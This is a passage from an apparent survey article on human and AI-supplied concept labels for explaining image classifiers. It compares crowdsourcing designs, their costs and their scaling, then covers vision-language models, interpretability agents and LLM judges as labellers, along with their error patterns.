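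Hobbyists are another possible source of labels. *Enabling Human-In-The-Loop Interpretability Methods of Machine Learning Models* (Zeng, 2021) adapted SECA's labelling task for people who want to learn to identify birds. The images came from a classifier for ten species, and the test used two, the American and the lesser goldfinch. Participants saw a diagram of the differences and practised on two photographs, then described the marked regions in four more. On average, more than 93% of their descriptions were correct, and the most common answer was correct every time.

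This is not comparable with the 0.48 and 0.61 above, which measure matches between lists of concepts. The task was also easier, because SECA's developers had already drawn the boxes, so participants didn't have to interpret a heatmap, and they needed few words to describe the parts and colours of two similar birds. In an earlier round of Zeng's project, one birdwatcher hoped the questions would not be too open, "because otherwise, I don't know what to fill in". The people who tested SECA's original form had the same difficulty.

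### What 300 images cost

Labeling 300 images takes 90 assignments, with ten images per assignment and three workers per image. At 28 minutes each, that is 42 hours of work. Balayn and colleagues do not report what they paid. At an assumed wage of \$15 an hour, the labels would cost \$630, or \$756 with a platform fee of 20%. For 100 images, the work would take 14 hours and cost \$210 before the fee.

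The researchers describe crowd work as the cheaper option, but their figures make this doubtful. According to Soilis, a trained annotator needed three to five hours for 300 images, while the crowd needed 8 to 14 times as long. If the workers earn \$15 an hour, the crowd is cheaper only if the trained annotator earns more than \$126 to \$210 an hour. Using three workers per image explains only part of the difference in time, since one worker per image would still take 14 hours in total. The three to five hours may leave out the time the annotators spent agreeing on a vocabulary, but that would have to be very long to account for the rest.

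A crowd has other advantages. Ninety assignments can run at the same time, so the labels could be ready the same day, and the developer's expectations are less likely to influence outside workers.

Once the table exists, answering further questions takes almost no time. Soilis contrasts this with TCAV, which took about two hours of computing on ordinary hardware to test one concept for one class, not counting the time to collect examples. But the labels apply only to one classifier. If the developer retrains it, the saliency maps change, and people have to label the new highlighted regions.

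### More than three classes

All of these experiments involved two or three classes, a limit that both the thesis and the paper acknowledge. Soilis expects tasks with tens or hundreds of classes to need far more images, because each concept's appearances are spread over more classes.

In the experiments, 300 images came to 100 to 150 per class. At 100 per class, a classifier with 1,000 classes would need 100,000 images. Three workers per image would take 14,000 hours in total and cost \$210,000 at the same wage.

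With only 300 images, the test could not find any significant concepts. At most 300 of the classes could appear in the table, one image each, and a concept would then need a chi-square value above about 340, but the highest possible value with 300 images is 300.

The cutoff of 0.2 would also stop working, because chance alone produces a higher V when there are many classes. For a concept unrelated to the predictions, V is typically about 0.08 with three classes and 300 images, but about 0.32 with 1,000 classes and ten images of each. A developer would have to raise the cutoff or test each class separately against all the others, which would multiply the number of tests by 1,000.

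Examining a few classes at a time is cheaper. Balayn and colleagues used photographs of only two or three classes to explain networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This approach works if the developer already knows which classes to compare. A table built from images of ambulances and moving vans can show that flashing lights separate the two, but flashing lights would not help the classifier tell an ambulance from a fire engine.

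## In what other ways can people supply concepts?

SECA's workers describe the highlighted regions of one photograph at a time, so the work grows with the number of images and classes. Because these regions show only what the classifier responded to, the descriptions leave out anything it overlooked. Other researchers have changed what people are shown, what they are asked, or both.

### Naming groups and naming fragments

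In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed annotators all the heatmaps for a class at once and let them sort the maps into groups and name the groups. A person who sees one heatmap at a time has to name it without knowing what else the same part of the network responds to.

Their classifier distinguished 200 bird species and had 4,096 units in the layer they wanted to explain, too many to sort. They attached a small network that compresses these into five units per species and reproduces the classifier's score as a weighted sum of the five. Accuracy did not change for 11 of the 12 species in the study. For each image, the researchers kept the smallest set of units that made up at least 90% of the positive part of the score, and drew a heatmap for each unit. This produced 1,502 maps for 691 images, about two per image.

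Five annotators sorted the maps and left roughly 20 to 40% of them unnamed for most species. They largely agreed on which ones to leave unnamed, since most maps got a name from all five or from none. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the picture or an unclear part of the background, which Hamidi-Haines and colleagues regard as a possible warning about the classifier. SECA could hide such a warning, because its form requires at least one label for every image.

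To compare two annotators, the researchers matched their groups and calculated the share of maps that fell in matching groups. For example, one annotator might have a group of 40 maps called "wing" that another splits into "open wing" (25) and "closed wing" (15). If each group may match only one other, the annotators agree on 25 of 40 maps, or 0.63. If a group may match several, they agree on all 40. The average agreement in the study was 0.78 with one match per group and 0.91 with several allowed.

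The annotators agreed less on the names. Under the strict rule, only 57% of the matched maps had names with the same meaning, even though "beak" and "nose" counted as the same. In 98% of cases, one name covered at least part of the other, but this is a generous criterion that also accepts "wing" and "wing and eye". The result fits Balayn and colleagues' suspicion that their crowd workers saw much the same things as the researchers but named them differently, though five people sorting pictures of birds can't confirm it.

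Maps from the same unit often fell into different groups. Only about half of the named maps had their unit's most common name, so giving each unit a single label, as in Network Dissection, would have mislabelled the other half. The researchers could also use the names to summarize a whole class. In one annotator's version, "eye" alone explained 88% of the predictions for the black-capped vireo. A bird expert could then judge whether the eye is enough to identify this species.

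These annotators also saw the rest of the photograph, which can influence how they name the highlighted region. In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) give the example of a map that highlights grass on a soccer field. Someone who sees the whole picture may write "soccer field", although only the grass is highlighted. Soilis had the same difficulty when he labelled partly highlighted hair as "long". Bianchi and colleagues address this with an online game, Deep Reveal, which hides everything outside the highlighted region.

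The player tries to guess the class of the hidden photograph from a random selection of the classifier's classes. The player can use up to five hints, each of which reveals more of the picture, but loses points for each one. After guessing, the player types in the features that helped. A label's score is the number of times players gave it, minus 0.1 for every hint those players used. A label given only by players who guessed wrong counts a quarter as much.

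The researchers used the game to explain 50 correct predictions by a network with ten classes. In each of nine layers, they grouped the units that responded to the same part of the image and merged each group into one map. This produced 1,954 maps, about 39 per photograph. The 210 players who labelled them were mostly computer engineering students. This is a lot of work for 50 predictions, but it shows how the features change from layer to layer. Matching the words remained a problem, as even a newer language model than SECA's treated "cross" and "crucifix" as different concepts.

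Although the mask removes one influence on the labels, guessing adds another, because a player trying to recognize a church looks for signs of a church. One map of a church photograph mainly highlighted the sky, yet the players' labels included "steeple" and "cross". This is a problem for an auditor, because background such as sky might reveal an accidental pattern. The hints also bring back some of the context the mask was meant to remove. SECA avoids the first problem by not telling workers the classifier's task. Researchers could combine the two ideas by keeping the mask and dropping the guess, although a small patch without context may be hard to recognize.

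Bianchi and colleagues then asked 165 people, 71% of whom had a background in AI, to rate the labelled maps and three methods without labels on seven-point scales. The labelled maps scored 5.82 for informativeness, significantly higher than every other method. Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, scored 5.02. The labelled maps did not differ significantly from Grad-CAM in understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness or satisfaction. A simpler version with only the last layer and one label per map scored 5.41 for informativeness. These ratings measure how informative people found the explanations, and an explanation with more words may easily seem more informative.

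### Asking for a verdict

People may not have to name anything if the aim is to find accidental patterns. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked workers only whether a feature was part of the object.

The features are units in the second-to-last layer of a "robust" network, one that its developers trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the image. Earlier research had found the units of such networks easier to interpret. This one had 2,048 of them, so Singla and Feizi picked five per class by their average contribution to the class score:

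$$\mathrm{IV}_{i,j} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

Here $\bar r_j(i)$ is the average activation of unit $j$ on images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the unit's weight in the score for that class. A unit with an average activation of 1.5 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 0.6.

The worker sees the five images that activate the unit most, each with a heatmap and a version altered to activate the unit more strongly. The altered images help when a heatmap is ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires. The worker also sees a definition of the class and three example photographs. The worker then decides whether the feature belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background, gives a reason, and rates their confidence. The feature counts as core if most of the five workers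 choose the main object, and as spurious if most choose a separate object or the background.

Singla and Feizi had workers judge 1,160 features, five for each of 232 ImageNet classes. The workers judged 160 features spurious, and 93 classes had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five spurious.

A single verdict can cover many images. For each spurious feature, the researchers took the 65 images of the class that activated it most, and asked workers whether the heatmaps of the five strongest and the five weakest showed the same thing. The majority said yes for 152 of the 160 features. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the dataset to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features among 5,000 class-feature pairs, affecting 357 classes. They also ran a stricter check on 260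 images per pair, which succeeded for 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. The labels are therefore less reliable for spurious features, which are the ones an auditor most needs to identify.

With five workers per pair, the verdicts for 1,000 classes took 25,000 answers, and the check took another 25,000. Using SECA with 100 images per class and three workers per image would require 300,000 image descriptions, and describing an image takes longer than choosing one of three options.

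Researchers can also use the heatmaps to test other classifiers, by adding noise to a feature's region and measuring how much accuracy falls. A standard network recognized drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Adding noise to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The workers' judgments alone could not have shown this, because they were about what "drake" means, not how the standard network behaves.

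The same feature can be core for one class and spurious for another. Mountains are part of a volcano but not of an alpine ibex, although the network used the same unit for both. A spurious feature can still be a good clue. Singla and colleagues give the example of a matchstick's flame, which may be so bright that it hides the stick and is then the best evidence that there is one. Singla and Feizi point out that their method may miss properties without a location in the image, such as a person's gender. They found more spurious features in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so looking at more than five per class would probably reveal others.

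In several recent studies, people check names that already exist. In perhaps the most common design, according to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), they see the images that activate a unit most and judge whether a given name fits. The score is the share of these images that show the concept. This can't reveal that a name is too broad, since "car" would fit all the top images of a unit that responds only to red sports cars. To address this, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) has workers judge a sample from the whole collection of images and calculates how well their answers correlate with the unit's activations. This method needs more answers and is more sensitive to mistakes. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", nine workers labeled each of 300 images.

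For *CFM* (2026), five workers per question rated how consistent a vision model's concepts were and labelled them in one or two words. General concepts, which are active on many different images, seemed less consistent to them and were harder to label than specific ones. In one study in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), fifteen participants checked the concept labels of images. In another, six checked the researchers' interpretation of the network's inner parts. Six people can catch an obvious error but are too few to estimate how often others would disagree.

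A study can also have people name concepts freely and then have people judge whether images contain them. *Exploratory Unstructured Data Analysis* (2026), which doesn't involve a classifier, began with 698 concepts that participants had written in concept maps. Two researchers turned these into a cleaned list of 343. Then 146 crowd workers answered "Does this image contain [concept]?" for all 34,300 pairs of a concept and one of 100 images, with at least three workers answering for each pair.

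A second round like this would solve two of SECA's problems. "Lamp" and "light" would be merged before counting, and several workers would judge whether a small flashing light was present even if only one had noticed it at first. For the 78 concepts and 300 images in SECA's pedestrian table, three workers per question would have to give 70,200 answers, so a developer might do this only for the concepts that look most important. The questions would also have to be about the highlighted region, not the whole image, or the table would lose its connection to the classifier.

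### What the classifier should have used

People can also supply concepts without any information about the classifier. According to Bianchi and colleagues, Mishra and Rzeszotarski (2021) asked people to outline the features needed to identify a class. Their crowdsourced experiments also varied how finely the concepts divided an image, and a balance between coarse and fine explanations helped people estimate a model's predictions. Tocchetti and colleagues (2022) collected concepts through a two-player game. One player asks closed questions to identify a hidden picture, and the other answers them and outlines the features they discuss.

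Concepts from these tasks should be easy to understand because they reflect how people recognize the class. For the same reason, they are as unlikely as ConEx's concepts to include an accidental pattern, such as the blue sky behind an ambulance.

However, such concepts can reveal what a classifier has missed. *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a photograph of a kitchen that a classifier labelled "conference room". The saliency map highlighted a chair and the ceiling. SECA would report these two concepts, but not that the classifier had overlooked the microwave, oven, counter and sink. The paper's method, Scalpel-HS, therefore gives two tasks to separate groups of workers.

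In the "really-knows" task, workers label the highlighted objects much as in SECA. They also describe relations between objects, such as a chair at a table, and rate from 1 to 20 how relevant each is to recognizing the scene. In the "should-know" task, workers see the photograph with a list of objects and relations that a program has detected. They correct the list's many errors, rate the relevance of each entry, and add what is missing. Finally, they choose the smallest set of concepts needed to identify the scene.

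Scalpel-HS compares the two sets of answers and describes each error as a triple of the true class, a concept and the predicted class. The triple (kitchen, −oven, conference room) means that the classifier mistook a kitchen for a conference room because it missed the oven. The triple (conference room, +sofa, living room) means that it mistook a conference room for a living room because of a sofa. The minus sign depends on the saliency map, so if the classifier used the oven but the map didn't highlight it, the oven will wrongly appear as missing.

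Scalpel-HS is meant to find errors that a classifier makes with high confidence, which a developer can't find by looking for uncertain predictions. To save work, a program groups images with similar contents and appearance, and workers label one representative of each group. If the classifier is confident but wrong about that image, Scalpel-HS also flags the other images in the group on which the classifier is confident.

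Sharifi Noorian and colleagues tested this by planting biases in two networks that recognize nine kinds of indoor scenes. For example, they selected the training photographs so that beds appeared only in bedrooms, or so that no kitchen had an oven. Workers labelled 300 images from each of two datasets. Each of the two tasks employed 300 workers and paid them \$1.15 each, for a total of \$690.

The researchers measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall in flagging confident errors. Across eight comparisons, Scalpel-HS scored an average of 31% higher than UUB, the best earlier method, with the advantage ranging from 3% to 64%. The advantage was smallest for missing concepts in the larger dataset, where UUB had better recall on one network (0.63 against 0.53). Among the planted biases, Scalpel-HS found all the errors from missing sofas in one dataset, but few of those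 from a missing "woman at table" in either dataset.

Adding the should-know task improved precision and recall by about 5% each over the really-knows task alone. Both tasks together improved precision by 26% and recall by 10% over a version without people, so most of the gain in precision came from the really-knows task, which resembles SECA's. But these figures only measure how well the method found errors, not how useful the findings are for fixing the classifier. For example, a developer who learns that a classifier overlooks ovens can add kitchen photographs with clearly visible ovens. *CHIME* (Biswas, Corti and colleagues, 2022) also estimates how concepts affect one another, as well as how they affect the prediction.

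### Teaching a concept by example

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a tool that lets an analyst pick examples of a concept from the images under study. An analyst with a suspicion about the network may then not need a crowd, or a separate set of example pictures as in TCAV. The tool cuts the images into segments and uses the network's activations to place similar segments next to each other on the screen. It can also mark segments from misclassified images, so the analyst can start with those.

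The analyst selects a few segments that show the concept and a few that don't. A very small network is trained on these segments to recognize the concept in the classifier's activations, which takes about 50 seconds. It then gives every segment a score from 0 to 1. The analyst corrects the most confident mistakes and retrains the network. In the researchers' preferred setting, the analyst supplies ten examples of each kind in the first round and four of each kind in each of three further rounds, for a total of 44.

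Zhao and colleagues tried this on the ten ImageNet classes that the network ResNet-101 classified worst. Orange and black stripes were important for tigers, tiger cats and tabbies, which the network often confused. Human faces were important for the tench. SECA's workers had also labelled people in the tench photographs, and Deep Reveal's players gave the label "person". The three results come from different networks, so the cause is probably the anglers in the photographs.

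They also examined a network that marks lost cargo on roads. It seemed to miss objects in the shadow of trees, so the analyst trained a concept finder for "shadow" and confirmed that the network did worse on images with shadows. The researchers then added artificial shadows to the training images. The overlap between the marked and the actual cargo rose from 50.6% to 53.1%, and in a second network from 57.4% to 58.6%. This is a useful test of an explanation because a wrong diagnosis is less likely to lead to a successful repair. But the researchers compared the added shadows only with unaltered images, so some of the gain could come from having more varied training images.

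A concept finder works only if the network's activations distinguish the concept. When the finder used the cargo network's activations, only about half of the 50 segments that scored highest for "dog" showed one, compared with about 90% when it used VGG-16's. The cargo network had learned to separate obstacles from the road, which doesn't require telling a dog from a box. A failed search can therefore be a sign that the network doesn't distinguish the concept, although the analyst may instead have chosen poor examples.

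The main weakness is that the results depend entirely on what one person notices. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the tool themselves and interviewed only one outside expert, so it is unclear how well other analysts would do with it.

### Matching the design to the purpose

The designs suit different users, depending on how many classes they want to examine and whether they already have a hypothesis:

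| What people see | What they do | Most suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| photograph with saliency map (SECA) | describe the highlighted regions | exploring a few classes, including combinations of concepts |
| all maps of a class together (Interactive Naming) | sort and name them | summarizing a class, and finding maps that nobody can name |
| only the highlighted region (Deep Reveal) | guess the class and name the clues | explaining single predictions layer by layer |
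| photograph and detected objects (Scalpel-HS, should-know task) | choose the concepts that identify the scene | finding what a classifier overlooks |
| a feature's top images and the class definition (Salient ImageNet) | decide whether the feature is part of the object | screening many classes for accidental patterns |
| segments from the images under study (ConceptExtract) | mark examples of one concept | testing a specific suspicion |

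A developer with 1,000 classes could collect verdicts first and then ask for descriptions only for the classes that need them. In Singla and colleagues' data, those would be the 357 classes with at least one spurious feature. At 100 images per class, SECA would still need 35,700 images, so the developer would have to start with the classes where errors do the most harm.

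## Can AI models label the concepts instead of people?

Balayn and colleagues had people label the concepts in 2021, partly because the segmentation model that Soilis had tried missed an ambulance's stripes, lights and colours. Such a model can only assign labels from the fixed list of classes in its training data.

Vision-language models, which relate images to text, don't have this limit. CLIP, for example, converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, and it was trained to make these lists similar when an image and a phrase belong together. It can therefore score how well any phrase, such as "orange stripe", fits an image. Newer models can also answer questions about a picture in full sentences. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) notes that developers of bottleneck models now use vision-language models to find concepts and label images, which saves a lot of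 human work.

### Scoring a list of words

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used CLIP to do the work of Network Dissection without any outlined images. Their method needs only a network, a set of unlabelled images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP first scores every word against every image:

$$P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$$

Here $I_i$ is CLIP's list of numbers for image $i$, and $T_j$ is its list for word $j$. The program then runs the same images through the network under study and records each unit's average activation. A unit gets the word whose scores best match its activations across the images. Here is an invented example:

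| Photograph | Unit's activation | CLIP score for "siren" | CLIP score for "ambulance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambulance, lights on | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| ambulance, lights off | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| police car, lights on | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| van | 0.0 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

"Siren" fits this unit better than "ambulance", but without the two middle photographs, both words would fit about equally well.

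Ordinary measures of similarity worked poorly, probably because they give too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. Oikarinen and Weng prefer a measure that focuses on the images that activate the unit most and penalizes words that fit almost any image.

CLIP-Dissect named all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. In a network's last layer, each unit stands for one class, so the correct name is known. For a network trained on scenes, CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58% of these units and Network Dissection for 44%, using the same word list. Units in inner layers have no known correct names, so Oikarinen and Weng judged the names given to 500 random units. They considered 65.5% a good match and noticed that some names were too general. One likely reason is that CLIP scores the whole picture and averaging a unit's activation discards where in the picture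 it responded, so the program can't detect that a unit responded only to the roof of an ambulance, for example.

### Naming a feature and then labelling images

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to find the words and record which images they apply to, two tasks that SECA gives to people.

The method used a sparse autoencoder to extract unnamed features from a trained classifier. To name each feature, GPT-4.1 received ten images that strongly activate the feature, with the relevant region highlighted, and ten that don't activate it. Half of the second set were as similar as possible to the first, which helps narrow down the name. GPT-4.1 was not allowed to use class names. A program then merged names with nearly the same meaning, much as SECA does with its word clusters.

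The researchers treated each name as a hypothesis about the feature, so they had GPT-4.1 mark the concept as present or absent in up to 1,000 images rather than use the feature's activation as the concept's value. GPT-4.1 received the images in grids of 25 next to a grid of reference images. The researchers then trained a bottleneck model on GPT-4.1's labels.

With about five concepts per prediction, this model recognized 73.7% of the birds in CUB, compared with 69.1% for the best competitor and 76.7% for the original classifier. On ImageNet, it reached 72.2%, compared with 62.2% for the best competitor and 76.2% for the original classifier.

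This accuracy is weak evidence that the names are right. De Santis and colleagues also replaced the concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". One earlier kind of bottleneck model nearly matched the original classifier with one or two of these phrases per prediction, because its labelling program checks for each concept only in images of the class expected to have it. A label that can be positive for only one species is almost the same as the species' name, whatever its wording. With the new method, which checks for each concept across all classes, real names did better than random phrases when each prediction used few concepts, but the advantage mostly disappeared at ten or more.

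The results also depend on the labelling model. Replacing GPT-4.1 with the open model InternVL3.5 made the names more generic and caused more of them to merge, leaving 1,768 concepts for ImageNet instead of 2,648. Accuracy fell from 72.2% to 56.8%.

### Choosing the words before the directions

CRAFT finds concept directions first and leaves naming for later. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order. In its method, Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), a language model first proposes 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. To estimate where each phrase applies, LAD draws a small red circle on the image at one position of a grid, uses CLIP to score the marked image against every phrase, and repeats this for each position.

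These scores form a table $S$, with a row for each position and a column for each phrase. LAD keeps the table fixed and looks for the directions $W$ that best reproduce the classifier's activations $A$:

$$A \approx S W^{\mathsf T}, \qquad W \ge 0$$

Suppose CLIP finds only "stripe" at one position, only "light" at a second and only "sky" at a third, each with a score of 1. If the classifier's activations there are (2, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), the directions for "stripe" and "light" are (2, 0) and (0, 3). The direction for "sky" is zero, so "sky" drops out of the explanation even though CLIP found it. For a new image, LAD uses the same directions and calculates how much of each is present.

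Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes by adding or removing concepts in order of importance and tracking the prediction. On scales where higher is better, LAD scored 0.973 for adding and 0.902 for removing, compared with 0.918 and 0.808 for CRAFT. *FACE*, whose concepts are unnamed, scored higher than LAD on removal, at 0.939. When the researchers let LAD learn the table $S$ instead of taking it from CLIP, its removal score fell to 0.507. The phrases therefore helped LAD find directions that matter to the classifier.

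However, the scores don't measure whether the names fit, because swapping the names of two directions after the calculation wouldn't change any score. Some of the examples are also doubtful. For photographs of skin lesions, phrases such as "skin irregularity" were mapped to the border of the lesion instead of the interior that doctors examine, and the removal score was only 0.418. In a vision transformer, "cold blooded", which isn't a visible property, was mapped to the rock and water around a crocodile.

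For ambulances, the concepts included the lettering and front grille, but also "urban street setting" and "paramedics nearby". LAD can find background patterns that ConEx would discard, but only if the language model lists them. It would almost certainly not list an accidental pattern, such as a date stamp on one class of photographs.

In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) found a trade-off between using clear words and describing CLIP accurately. To explain CLIP's predictions, they started with directions based on a list of phrases, then adjusted the directions until they reproduced those predictions. Putting more emphasis on reproducing CLIP raised accuracy slightly in one test, from 69.9% to 70.6%, but added concepts unrelated to the image to the explanations.

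### An agent that runs experiments

To test whether a classifier relies on blue sky, a person could edit the sky and see whether the score changes. In an interpretability agent, a language model plans and runs such experiments by itself. The Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent (MAIA), from 2024, was an early example for vision models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) extends MAIA into SAIA, an agent that also checks its conclusions.

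SAIA, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first proposes attributes that might affect the classifier. It can look up the images with the highest scores, generate new ones, edit existing ones and run them all through the classifier. Once it reaches a conclusion, a second copy of the language model describes images with and without the attribute, and an image generator creates them from the descriptions. If the classifier's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, SAIA examines the exceptions and begins another round. In one case, it first concluded that a teddy bear detector relied on educational settings, then found that pictures of children playing with the bear scored highest. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

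To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 classifiers that each depend on a known attribute. Each classifier combines an object detector with an attribute detector and lowers its score if the attribute is absent. For example, a bird classifier might give its full score only when the bird is on a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the scores better than MAIA's. When GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the correct answer, it chose SAIA's in about 60% of cases where the dependence was strong. This lead is modest, and the simple dependences built into these classifiers may be easier to discover than those a network learns in training.

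In ten further classifiers, the score depended on two attributes. Five of them required both attributes to be present, and SAIA found both in four of these (80%), while MAIA found both in none. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one classifier (20%), probably because it stopped after finding the first attribute.

SAIA also reported that CLIP recognizes teachers partly by classrooms, and that YOLOv8, a detector used for driving scenes, responds more strongly to pedestrians at crosswalks. Auditors look for accidental patterns like these, and the agent found them without needing a saliency map or a list of concepts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a newer agent that uses a similar cycle of hypotheses and experiments to study parts of language models.

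However, SAIA did worse with unusual dependences, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men than to women. Li and colleagues suspect that the underlying language model is biased towards familiar associations, which limits its hypotheses. The image generator can also cause errors. If it always adds a night sky to flashing lights, the agent may attribute the effect of the darkness to the lights.

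### Better patches, but no names

The Milan group that created the Deep Reveal game has since automated another part of the work. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification* (Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called ABC. As in the game, a program groups the units that respond to the same part of an image, producing three to eight maps per image. ABC then crops the most active region of each map instead of showing the map to a player, and sorts the crops into concepts with the same kind of decomposition as CRAFT. It chooses the number of concepts automatically, discards incoherent ones and merges near-duplicates.

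The researchers compared ABC with CRAFT in a matching game with 216 people, mostly university students. Players saw one image and chose which of three groups of pictures showed the same concept. They scored 94.9% with ABC's concepts and 69.3% with CRAFT's. Some of this gap may come from the merging, because a player choosing between two groups of nearly identical pictures can easily pick the wrong one. Removing the most important concepts lowered the class score in a similar way for both methods, so ABC's concepts were clearer and matched the classifier about as well as CRAFT's.

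ABC's concepts are sets of unnamed crops, and the researchers leave automatic naming to future work. The choice of name can affect the explanation. For example, VGG-16 classified a photograph of a volcano as a traffic light. The most important concept consisted of crops of traffic lights hanging from cables, but in the volcano photograph it matched power lines. Anyone who had named the concept "traffic light" would have missed the cable-like lines that probably caused the error.

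### Agreement with human labels

De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels with human ones for 293 bird attributes in CUB, using 25 images for each. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time when given only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when also given reference images. Agreement rose to 74.0% when it received one image at a time instead of a grid of 25.

These figures are hard to interpret. The human labels are themselves unreliable, since each came from a single non-expert worker who had to distinguish, for example, a red belly from a rufous (reddish-brown) one. The researchers also don't report how often the attributes were present in the sample. If an attribute occurs in one image in ten, answering "absent" every time gives 90% agreement. The comparison shows that reference images and single-image questions help, but not whether GPT-4.1 or the workers made more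 mistakes.

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested bottleneck models trained on automatic labels against expert labels on three datasets. Every model used the experts' list of concepts, so any disagreement came from the labelling, not the choice of concepts. The automatic labels could still differ considerably from the experts', and good class predictions did not guarantee good concepts. In their illustrative example, a model wrongly detects a necktie and uses it to tell male from female celebrities, so its prediction may be right even though the stated reason is false.

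Wrong labels also make a bottleneck model harder to correct. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a test with images of robots in which at most one uncertain concept per image could be corrected before the model predicted the class. Expert corrections raised accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%, while corrections from a language model lowered it to 83.9%. In a second setting, expert corrections raised accuracy from 77.6% to 81.8%, and the language model's corrections raised it to 80.5%.

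Automatic labels are much cheaper than crowdsourced ones. In De Santis and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 cost \$0.02 to name a concept and \$0.14 to look for it in about 1,000 images. At that price, the 23,400 yes-or-no answers for SECA's pedestrian table (78 concepts in 300 images) would cost about \$3, or \$82 if the model were shown one image at a time. The earlier estimate for crowd workers was \$630 for 300 images. SECA's workers also come up with the words and describe only the highlighted regions, but these differences in the task are unlikely to explain the whole difference in cost.

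AI models can also use more specific terms than most crowd workers. GPT-4.1's concepts for the great grey shrike included "black mask across eyes" and "white wingbars on gray wings". For skin lesions, it used the medical term "blue-white veil". But a precise term is only useful if the model applies it correctly, and a developer without medical training can't easily check whether a lesion has a blue-white veil.

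### AI models as judges

Some researchers also use AI models to rate finished explanations. For *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) first collected human judgements to compare with such ratings. People saw an image and the main concepts that each of two bottleneck models had used to classify it, then chose the more useful explanation or declared a tie. Three people judged each of 900 pairs of explanations. All three agreed on only 31% of the pairs, and 12% had no majority.

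Karadag and colleagues then had five small open models rate each explanation separately from 1 to 9, and added up the ratings. When most people preferred one explanation, it also had the higher total 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 83.3% on images where people were unanimous. It fell to 56.9% when ties were included, compared with about 35% for guessing. The researchers chose this rating method from 21 combinations of models and scales using the same human judgements, so the figures are probably slightly too high.

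When the models chose between two explanations, swapping the order changed their choice in 17 to 33% of cases, depending on the model. Rating each explanation separately avoids this problem.

Neither the people nor the AI models had any evidence about how the classifier worked. The AI models were told to judge whether the concepts were relevant and whether their weights were *plausible*. If a bottleneck model relied on blue sky to recognize ambulances, an explanation that accurately reported this would probably get a low rating, even though an auditor would find it more valuable than a convincing list of stripes and lights. Karadag and colleagues accept that a high rank does not prove that an explanation is faithful.

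### When the model names the usual scene

An AI model that labels concepts has learned from vast numbers of pictures and captions which things usually appear together. This helps when an object is small or blurred, but it can also lead the model to label a flashing light because the vehicle is an ambulance, even if the light is out of view or the classifier responded to something else.

Like the misnamed lobster antennae, such errors are more harmful to SECA's statistics than random ones. Suppose a classifier has labelled 150 photographs as ambulances and 150 as vans. The salient regions include a light in 75 of the ambulances and 10 of the vans. An AI model finds all of these but also reports 60 lights that aren't there:

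| Labels | Ambulances with "light" | Vans with "light" | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| all correct | 75 | 10 | 0.48 |
| 60 false labels, half in each class | 105 | 40 | 0.43 |
| 60 false labels, all on ambulances | 135 | 10 | 0.83 |

If an AI model's concept-labeling errors correlate with the image class, the link between the concept and the class looks much stronger, even though the classifier has not changed. A larger sample would not help, because the labeling model would repeat the same mistake.

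People make similar mistakes, for example when players of Deep Reveal found a steeple in the sky. Several workers may disagree, though, which shows that a label is uncertain. Asking the same AI model several times is a weaker check, and even different models may share an error if they learned from similar pictures.

A developer can reduce the risk by withholding the predicted class and showing the model only the highlighted region. Adding heatmaps to the example images also seems to help. In early results from *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), this typically raised the F1 score of automatic descriptions by about 0.2. But highlighting can also mislead a model. GPT-4.1 gave some features of harmless moles names about skin tone, and De Santis and colleagues suspect it did so because the highlighting covered the skin around the mole.

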